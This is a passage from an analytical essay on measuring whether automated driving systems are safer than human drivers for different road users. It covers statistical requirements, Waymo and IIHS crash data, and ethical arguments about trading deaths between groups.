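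Comparing an automated driving system with the average fleet can also overstate its benefit to some groups more than others. Airbags and a strong body protect the people inside a new car but do little for anyone it hits. A system installed in new cars could therefore have a lower rate of occupant deaths than the average fleet, with no change in the rate of pedestrian deaths, even if it drove no better than people do. Comparing it with people driving equally modern cars would remove most of that advantage.

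### Miles, hours and people

Scanlon and colleagues catalogued nearly 20 studies from the past decade that set benchmarks for driving systems, and all of them measured exposure in vehicle miles. Companies and governments already record vehicle miles, and when every category uses the same miles, the categories' rates add up to the overall rate. Occupant deaths per mile ridden and pedestrian deaths per mile walked better measure the danger each person faces, but they can't be added together.

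Slow vehicles compare better by the hour than by the mile, as the figures for buses showed. A driverless taxi that matches human-driven cars in pedestrian deaths per mile but averages half their speed would kill half as many pedestrians per hour. The hourly rate may matter more to someone who lives on a busy street. A fleet that often drives empty can match human-driven cars per vehicle-mile and still have a higher death rate per person-mile.

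Researchers must also use the same unit for autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, warn against comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet whose cars crashed as often as everyone else's would therefore look about 1.8 times as dangerous if someone compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes.

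The same mistake with deaths would distort some categories more than others. When an occupant dies in a collision between two cars, both vehicles are involved in that death. But according to NHTSA, 90% of pedestrian deaths in 2024, and 97% of deaths among children on foot, happened in crashes involving only one vehicle. Dividing all the deaths in a fleet's crashes by its miles, and comparing the result with national deaths per mile, would make the fleet look more dangerous for car occupants than it is, while hardly affecting its figures for pedestrians.

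### How many miles without a death?

Suppose that a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone. If its true death rate were as high as the human rate *H*, the expected number of deaths would be *nH*, and the probability of seeing none would be e<sup>−*nH*</sup>. (This is the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events.) To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is lower than *H*, researchers need that probability to be no more than 5%:

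e<sup>−*nH*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = 3.0 / *H*

The number of event-free miles required is thus about 3 divided by the benchmark rate. At 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the early estimate for 2024, it is 250 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

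The distance grows quickly for smaller categories. These figures use NHTSA's counts for 2024 and the 3,294 billion miles that Americans drove that year:

| Category | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road users | 39,254 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 0.215 | 1.4 billion |
| Children under 15, in any role | 1,032 | 0.031 | 9.6 billion |
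| Children on foot | 172 | 0.0052 | 57 billion |

The distance needed to gather enough evidence about children on foot is more than 200 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Drivers in the United States together cover that distance in about six days, so a system that took over most American driving would supply the evidence within weeks, but by then every child in the country would be exposed to it.

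A single death raises the mileage needed to pass the test. With one death, a fleet needs about 4.7/*H* miles, or 395 million at the rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, and with two it needs 525 million. Good systems would also often fail the test of driving *n* = 3/*H* miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of having none.

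Engineers could add test miles cheaply through simulation, but simulated traffic relies on recordings of real roads. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that runs 10 billion simulated miles based on 100 million recorded ones. Many dangers that occur less than once in 100 million miles would be missing from the recordings. Human drivers kill a child on foot far less often than that, about once every 19 billion miles.

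All these calculations assume that researchers know nothing about the car except its mileage and crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes an alternative that estimates how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from the car's design and testing. This is closer to how engineers reason, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

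### Showing a 20% improvement

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was 20% below the human rate. Their answer was 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for a more dependable test. Both are far above 275 million, because a fleet that is only 20% safer will kill people, and researchers then have to distinguish its deaths from a slightly larger number expected under human driving. The formula is

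*n* = *s* × ((1.645 + *z*) / (*H* − *s*))<sup>2</sup>

where *s* is the fleet's true rate, 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and *z* depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it will detect an improvement that really exists. With *z* = 0 the power is only 50%, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would fail half the time. That gives 5 billion miles. Raising the power to 80% requires a *z* of 0.842 and 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. The difference of 25 has to stand out against random variation of about 10 in the fleet's own count.

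The formula relies on an approximation that is reasonable for Kalra and Paddock's 99 deaths but poor for a very safe fleet, which may have only a handful. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, for using this approximation, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculated that showing a 25% reduction in fatal freeway crashes would take between 8.4 and 21.4 billion miles, depending on the city, while showing a 75% reduction would take between 0.7 and 1.9 billion. Kalra and Paddock noted that uncertainty in the human rate would increase the mileage required, but Waymo's analysis suggests that this uncertainty adds little random error once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles. Uncertainty about whether the benchmark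 describes the right drivers, roads and cars is more serious.

The same formula shows why a risk transfer could go unnoticed for a long time. If a system halved total deaths from American rates but killed 50% more child pedestrians, researchers could establish its overall superiority with 80% power after roughly a billion miles. Detecting the rise in child deaths with the same power would take about 700 billion miles, or more than a fifth of a year's driving in the United States. Over that distance, the system would kill about 56 child pedestrians, compared with 37 for human drivers.

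### Finding no difference does not prove parity

Suppose a fleet causes two deaths in 250 million miles, where human drivers would cause three. A statistical test would find no significant difference. The company might then announce that its cars are as safe as human drivers, even though two deaths are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate slightly more than twice the human one. The evidence is weaker still for rarer kinds of death. If a fleet drove a billion miles without killing a child pedestrian, that would rule out only rates more than 57 times that of human drivers.

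Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one, and they use a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, they decide how much worse the new drug could be and still be acceptable. Then they test whether they can rule out anything worse. Kalra and Paddock suggest that regulators might do this for automated vehicles if people agreed to accept performance slightly below that of human drivers while expecting the vehicles to do better.

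Allowing a margin can greatly reduce the distance required. The highest rate that regulators would tolerate then replaces *H* in the formula above. Kalra and Paddock's fleet, which is 20% safer than human drivers, would need about 5 billion miles to show with 80% power that it was no more than 10% worse than them, instead of the 11 billion needed to show that it was better. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers could never prove that it was safer, but could show in about 14 billion miles that it was no more than 20% worse. A margin of 50% would reduce that distance to 2.3 billion miles.

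Statistics can't determine what the margin should be. If driving systems took over all American driving, a margin of 10% would allow about 3,900 additional deaths a year at 2024 rates. For children on foot, the same percentage would allow 17, but no fleet could test a margin that narrow in any reasonable time. If regulators chose margins wide enough to make the test practical, they would have to tolerate the largest percentage increase for the smallest group. Allowing the same number of additional deaths in every category would not solve this, because a hundred would be 0.3% of all road deaths but 58% of the deaths of children on foot.

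Some people want proof that a system is clearly safer than human drivers before it is allowed to operate. Whether waiting for that proof would reduce or increase deaths is a separate question.

### Testing many categories

Testing more categories makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a system is exactly at parity in ten independent categories, and researchers test each one for an increase in deaths, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A common correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real increases harder to detect. With ten categories, the distance needed to detect a 50% increase in deaths among children on foot would nearly double, to about 1.3 trillion miles.

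A company that wants to prove that no category is worse off does not need the correction, because its system has to pass all ten tests and a lucky pass in one is not enough to support a false claim. But a good system can easily fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%. Regulators who demanded statistical proof of parity in every category would therefore reject almost every system at first, including ones that were no more dangerous than human drivers in any category.

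Researchers can also choose categories that produce the result they want. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo warn that as mileage grows, an evaluator could run many analyses and publish only the favourable ones, or wait until a particular result became statistically significant. They recommend publishing the benchmarks, the outcomes to be studied and the expected mileage before a fleet has driven far. This would also make it harder for a critic to search through dozens of groups and report only the one that looked worst.

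Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting the data reduces the power of every test. But a long record from earlier versions can hide a new problem. If an update made the cars more dangerous to cyclists, the combined cyclist rate would rise slowly because most of the miles would predate the update.

### From injuries to deaths

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure them sooner. Using 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers, and 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement. A fleet would need far more miles to show that it was no worse for a smaller category, such as child pedestrians. NHTSA estimates that 6,615 children were injured on foot in 2024, and at that rate a fleet would need about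 1.5 billion miles without injuring one.

Predicting deaths from injuries requires a stable ratio between them, but that ratio differs greatly between groups of road users. In 2024 pedestrians were 3% of the people injured on American roads and 18% of those killed. About 10 pedestrians were injured for each one killed, compared with 38 among child pedestrians and 73 among all other road users. If a driving system halved injuries to everyone else but doubled them among pedestrians, and deaths in each group changed in proportion, total injuries would fall by 46% and total deaths by only 23%, while pedestrian deaths would double.

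Counting pedestrians separately from other road users helps, but injuries can still be a misleading guide to deaths within a category. Between 2023 and 2024, American pedestrian deaths fell by 3.9%, while NHTSA's estimate of pedestrian injuries, which comes from a sample of police reports, rose by 5.0%. Deaths and minor injuries also tend to come from different kinds of crashes. On the freeways that Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues studied, rear-end collisions made up 45% to 53% of police-recorded crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones. A system could prevent most rear-end collisions and greatly improve its injury record without affecting the crashes that cause most deaths.

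Injury figures for human drivers are also incomplete. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries never reach police records, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries to allow for this. But the share missing varies by type of road user. When San Francisco's health department compared police reports with hospital records, the police reports were missing 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians. A single correction for all road users would therefore make the benchmark too low for some groups and too high for others.

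Serious injuries are a better guide to deaths than minor injuries, though they take longer to accumulate. Koopman and Widen doubt that even sophisticated predictions from milder crashes would capture every danger, because all the cars in a fleet run the same software. A defective update or a citywide power cut could cause many severe crashes at once, even after years of injury data with no sign of the danger.

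## What the crash records show for each group

Almost everything researchers know about how driverless cars affect different road users comes from one company, Waymo, which publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. Its latest figures, released on September 24 (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

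No group in Waymo's data fared worse than the human benchmark, but some groups benefited more than others. The data are most limited on deaths and on children.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Since 2021 a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Waymo takes its counts from those reports, so outsiders can check them. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone reported being hurt, inside or outside its car, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either. For the most serious category, it requests the police report and checks whether the officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury.

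The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and covers only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. Waymo raises the injury figure to account for unreported crashes and weights each district by how much its own cars drive there. The resulting benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its rate is 65% below the benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% below in San Francisco, where the gap is largest mainly because the benchmark is so high.

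The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number its benchmark predicts for the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
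| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |
| **All injury crashes** | **about 1,024** | **about 183** | **−82%** |

The totals are calculated from Waymo's overall percentage. They exceed the sum of the rows by 35 expected crashes and 16 actual ones. These extra crashes appear to be head-on and reversing collisions.

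These results have been fairly stable. In June, with 220 million miles of data, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 93% for pedestrians and 84% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The reduction has since grown by two points for cyclists and shrunk by two for motorcyclists, but each group has so few crashes that one more or one fewer changes its percentage by about two points.

### Gains inside and outside the car

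System X helped people inside cars most and left some people outside them worse off. Waymo's cars, by contrast, had 24 crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 88% fewer than the 201 expected from the benchmark. Their other injury crashes were 81% below the benchmark.

The differences among the three vulnerable groups may be due to chance. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's counts, the true reduction could be anywhere from 84% to 97% for pedestrians, 74% to 94% for cyclists and 63% to 92% for motorcyclists. The range for front-to-rear crashes is 36% to 58%, which is below all three, so the smaller reduction there is almost certainly real.

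This is because a driving system can avoid hitting the car ahead but has little control over the driver behind. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the benchmark. Here too, the share is higher although the rate is lower. Even if Waymo's cars cause some of these collisions by braking needlessly, they still have about half as many as human drivers do.

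Airbag deployments give a rough idea of how the safety gains divide between people in Waymo's cars and people in the cars they collide with. Crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle were 82% below the benchmark, and those in which one fired in the Waymo were 95% below it. Subtracting the second group from the first leaves about 67 crashes in which airbags fired only in other vehicles, 55% fewer than the roughly 149 that human driving would have produced. Part of the gap probably comes from front-to-rear crashes, since an impact sets off the front airbags of the car behind much more readily than those of the car it hits. People in other vehicles have gained too, though apparently considerably less than people riding in Waymo's.

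### The insurers' own count

Waymo chose the methods behind all these figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a separate comparison in July 2026, using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. That comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), began with 1,692 federal records from every company that had reported a crash at this level of automation. Many described the same event, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the descriptions were too incomplete to use, which left 736.

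Most of the 736 reported robotaxi crashes were minor. Human drivers rarely call the police over a scraped bumper, so comparing all of these crashes with police records would make robotaxis look misleadingly bad. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the car's costly sensors and well-known company name. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and kept the maybes to be cautious. Of the remaining 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered 50 million miles.

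By that count, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure depends heavily on which crashes the researchers discarded. If they had kept all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, Waymo's rate would have been 83% above the human one. But for the two rates to be equal, they would have to have wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 crashes they removed, or 45%. They found signs of police involvement in the federal records for 16% of the discarded crashes across all companies. Different judgements about which crashes to discard could change the 68% figure considerably without making Waymo's rate higher than the human one.

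IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash instead, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

Waymo's own data show its biggest advantage in San Francisco, where the two studies use very different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues put human injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 6.71. The lower figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, and counts only crashes in police records. Waymo's figure concentrates on the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark fits its cars' actual routes better,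 but because it is five times as high, it leaves much more room for error in the adjustments. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

The IIHS study has very little data on vulnerable road users. It found one reportable driverless Waymo crash with a pedestrian, one with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists. The cyclist rate was 19% above the human rate, but human drivers would have had about 2.5 such crashes over the same distance, so the difference is about half a crash. The statistical range for the cyclist rate runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

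A rough way to get more from the two studies is to apply the IIHS human rates to Waymo's longer record.

| Crashes with | Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, IIHS human rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 14 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 14 |

This comparison is biased against Waymo because the IIHS rates omit crashes that weren't reported to the police and include suburbs where fewer people walk or cycle, while Waymo's counts include every alleged injury. It still shows a clear reduction in pedestrian crashes, of 69%. The reductions for cyclists and motorcyclists shrink to 34% and 42%, and with so few crashes either could be due to chance. The claim that cyclists and motorcyclists are much safer around Waymo's cars therefore depends on Waymo's adjustments being roughly right, much more than the claim about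 pedestrians does.

Teoh and colleagues also examined front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles. Waymos hit the car ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, and were hit from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below. The 40% difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

An earlier study, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding's *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (2024), matched crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn or dusk and twice as high in turns. The researchers had no mileage for those conditions, and many of the automated vehicles were test cars with a person at the wheel. Waymo's 96% reduction in intersection crashes suggests that the finding about turns no longer applies to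 its cars. The newer studies do not show whether the finding about dawn and dusk still holds, because Waymo does not adjust for time of day and Teoh and colleagues counted dawn and dusk as daylight.

### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, raised several objections to Waymo's figures in a February 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. Hawkins (2026) quotes the letter and Waymo's replies in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*.

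The group calculated that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers. The group's president, Cathy Chase, argued that empty cars lower the injury rate regardless of how well they drive, and that a company whose purpose is to carry people shouldn't claim a safety benefit from crashes with nobody on board. Waymo concedes that part of its advantage comes from empty cars, but says it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag crashes, because its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the seat.

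The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how much the empty cars lower Waymo's injury crash rate. Of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's injury crash rate was 75% below the human rate. If the empty cars had carried people, and their crashes had hurt someone as often as those of the occupied cars, Waymo's rate would have been about 66% below the human rate. Chase is right that the headline percentages include a benefit unrelated to driving skill, but it accounts for a small part of the total reduction and none of the reduction for pedestrians.

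The letter also says that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with roughly 30% for human drivers. A larger share doesn't show that Waymo has these crashes more often. The shares were also nearly equal among crashes that the IIHS researchers thought worth reporting to the police, with front-to-rear crashes making up 30% for Waymo and 31% for human drivers.

Waymo has driven enough to show that its fleet does clearly better on injury crashes, with 183 where 1,024 were expected. The group also complains that Waymo has driven too little. It compared Waymo's mileage with the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023, and its research director, Shaun Kildare, called Waymo's total "a drop in the bucket". But a sample's reliability depends on how many crashes it contains, however far everyone else drove. Kildare's objection is much stronger for deaths.

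Other critics doubt that Waymo's driving is comparable to the human driving it is measured against. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, who notes that Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark only partly corrects for this, because about a fifth of the non-freeway human crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Liu also wants experiments that control for weather and road conditions, and raw data that the company has not selected. Waymo responds that it already publishes its crash and location data.

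### Children and the limits of federal reports

Neither Waymo nor the IIHS researchers calculate a separate rate for children, so only a crude check is possible from the available figures. Children under 15 make up about 9% of pedestrians injured on American roads, so eight or nine of the 93 pedestrian crashes in Waymo's benchmark would have injured a child. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians of any age. Even if all seven had involved children, that would be slightly fewer than the eight or nine expected from human drivers.

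That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't establish parity. Dense city districts may have fewer children on the street than the country as a whole, which would lower the expected number. A count of seven is also compatible with a true rate twice as high. We also can't infer anything about deaths from that count, because human drivers kill a child on foot only about once every 19 billion miles.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which led to a recall, but an illegal pass that hits nobody does not raise the injury rate.

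Some gaps arise because federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash. A collision that injures four children in a car counts the same as one that bruises a single adult. If a crash seriously injures a cyclist and slightly injures a passenger, the report leaves out the passenger's injury. Waymo defends counting by crash, partly because injuries per mile would appear to fall as a fleet grew. Two of its cars would more often be in the same collision, which would add both cars' miles but count the injured people only once. That is a reasonable defence of the measure for comparing fleets, but nobody can calculate from crash counts how many people in each group were hurt.

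Operators do not have to report mileage. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo want companies to release enough mileage detail to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS want the government to require mileage reports by month and place, with supervised driving kept separate. They also recommend a single record for each crash, the injury scale that police already use, and a ban on blacking out entire descriptions. Since June 2025, NHTSA has partly addressed one of their complaints by setting minimum damage thresholds close to those for police reports, which should remove many reports of scraped bumpers.

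### Deaths in crashes with driverless cars

By January 2026, when Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, Zipper counted two fatal crashes involving its cars, neither of which the company had directly caused. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another driver hit him and fled.

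This list excludes two better-known cases. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a human safety driver. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her 20 feet to the kerb. She survived. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed it the following year.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing Waymo's miles by its deaths gives a worse rate than the human average of about one death per 80 million miles. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison mixes units because it attributes a death in San Francisco's seven-vehicle crash entirely to Waymo. Two deaths are also far too few to establish a rate, as Raifman agreed. Philip Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

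Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries into one rate, and says it will separate them once it has driven far enough. Reporting serious injuries alone would be misleading, since a system that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to have become safer. But the combined figure can mislead too, because serious injuries greatly outnumber deaths. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes in the combined category, two in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix, compared with 58 for human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet could therefore prevent nearly every serious injury but no deaths, and still report a reduction of about 90%.

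The two known fatal crashes happened in those same two areas, so they are probably among the three. If so, Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes, roughly what human driving might have produced, and only one crash in which someone was seriously injured and nobody died, which is remarkably few. The 95% reduction is strong evidence of fewer serious injuries, but it is almost no evidence about deaths.

Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, replacing each human driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that driverless cars could prevent many deaths, but simulating crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds of crashes that software might cause.

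### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. It said that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, which drew on video and were reported by Land Line, five vehicles were queued at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the vehicle in front.

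The Waymo braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before it hit the girl. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost at once, and a Waymo remote-assistance employee in Michigan contacted 911, according to the Santa Monica Lookout. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

EVMagz reported that Waymo said a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. The actual impact, at 6 mph, carried less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the software's faster reaction spared her a much worse injury.

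But the comparison appears to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed, and a small difference in speed would have changed the outcome. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so in the distance the Waymo took to slow from 17 to 6 mph, it could have stopped completely from just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). By the same calculation, Waymo's modelled human would have stopped in time from a little under 10 mph. A careful driver passing a line of cars outside a school might already have been going that slowly. The model compares how quickly each driver reacts after a child appears, so it can't show whether the car should have slowed down before she did.

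NHTSA is examining that second question, including how the cars behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times and whether they obey posted speed limits. As of September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined its probable cause.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No other operator has published enough data to calculate comparable rates. In January 2026 an IIHS spokesman, Joseph Young, told Zipper that there was too little data on the ride services of Tesla and Zoox, Waymo's main American rivals, to draw any conclusions. The IIHS study's sample of 736 crashes includes 53 involving Zoox, and the researchers thought a person might have reported ten of those to the police. Without Zoox's mileage, it is impossible to tell whether ten such crashes is a good or bad record.

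Cruise illustrates the problem better because it had more crashes. The researchers judged 41 of its driverless cars' crashes reportable, including two with pedestrians, one with a cyclist and one with a motorcyclist. Side-on collisions between cars at intersections made up 29% of the total, compared with 17% for Waymo. Cruise's cars may have been worse at intersections, or they may only have had fewer crashes of other kinds or driven more on streets with busy intersections.

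Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where the American reporting rules don't apply. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that, as far as they knew, only Waymo had released both crash and mileage data for researchers to use. Researchers can't use Waymo's results to judge the other companies' cars, which have different sensors and software and may distribute risk differently among the people around them.

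## Whether lives saved in one group can offset deaths in another

No crash record yet shows a driving system that protects one group at another's expense, so the argument about whether such a trade could be acceptable relies on invented cases. System X, which prevents 520 deaths but adds 20 among children on foot, is one of them. Someone who favours it could argue as follows:

1. Every road death is equally bad, whoever dies.
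2. Fewer deaths are better than more.
3. The choice is between whole systems, so nobody can have the lives System X saves without the deaths it adds.
4. A regulator should therefore prefer the system with fewer deaths, even if one group loses.

On this reasoning, System X, with 500 deaths, is better than human driving, with 1,000. It is also better than System Y, under which every group would be safer than with human drivers but 650 people would die. The last step of the argument assumes that a regulator ought to choose whichever option has the best outcome. Some critics reject only that assumption.

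### Does every death count the same?

The case for giving all deaths equal weight is that everyone's life matters equally. In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." If a child pedestrian's death counted for more than a driver's, the driver's family could ask why his life counted for less. One answer is that a child loses more years of life, which may justify some extra weight. But System X still does better than human driving unless a child pedestrian's death counts at least 26 times as much as any other death.

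In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman doubts that any set of weights would work. Should a pedestrian's death count twice as much as an occupant's, or three times? What if the pedestrian is a child? He thinks a single total, however weighted, lets one group's safety concerns override another's. This objection applies to equal weights too, so it is an objection to adding deaths together, and someone could share it while believing that every death is equally bad.

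### Taurek and the coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined owning a small supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same for fifty people against one. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked whom they would be worse for, since each person would lose only his own life and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Someone rescuing valuables from a fire takes five rather than one because together they are worth more to him. Taurek thought it a mistake to treat people that way, because a person's death matters chiefly for what that person loses.

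If Taurek is right, neither the 520 deaths that System X prevents nor the 20 it adds outweighs the other. His view therefore gives the children no special protection, and a regulator who followed it would toss a coin to choose between human driving and System X.

Taurek argued that David could keep the drug if it were his own, and that anyone else who owned it must therefore be free to give it to him. Parfit replied that this permission belongs to David alone. A person may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that a bystander who loses nothing may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. A regulator is in the bystander's position. Parfit also thought that harms to different people can be added together. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. He agreed that giving everyone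 a chance has some value, but thought that saving five lives outweighs it.

Taurek made an exception for special obligations. He held that an army doctor with five dying soldiers could not give the last of a drug to a foreign friend instead. Road regulators arguably have a similar duty to everyone who uses the roads, so a coin toss is a poor model for their decisions. But they owe the same duty to children on foot, so it doesn't settle whether those children may be put at greater risk to save more people overall. Hardly anyone would toss a coin to choose between a road system with 500 deaths and one with 1,000, and Parfit's replies show that Taurek's reasons don't require it.

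### Separate persons

A more widely shared objection is that adding up gains and losses ignores the separateness of persons. It can make sense to accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. John Rawls objected that utilitarians, who favour whatever produces the greatest total well-being, apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if one person's gain could make up for another's loss. The additional children who die under System X do not benefit from the survival of people in cars.

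The appeal to the separateness of persons is most persuasive when many small gains are set against one large loss. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing many others a mild headache. A utilitarian has to let Ann die if enough people would be spared, which most people find unacceptable. Similarly, if System X's only advantage were to shorten everyone's journey by five minutes, the separateness of persons would explain why the total time saved, however large, could not justify the deaths of 20 children.

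But the 520 people who would survive because of System X are separate persons too, and each has as much to lose as a child on foot. As Parfit points out, someone can believe that one great harm outweighs any number of much smaller ones and still think numbers count when the harms are equal. The separateness of persons therefore gives a regulator a reason to ignore cheaper fares and shorter trips when judging System X, but it doesn't rule out counting the lives on each side.

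### Is the package fixed?

A regulator has good reason to compare whole systems, because the same software in the same cars both lowers the risk to occupants and raises the risk to children on foot. If the regulator rejected System X because people can imagine a better version, human drivers would kill 1,000 people in the meantime.

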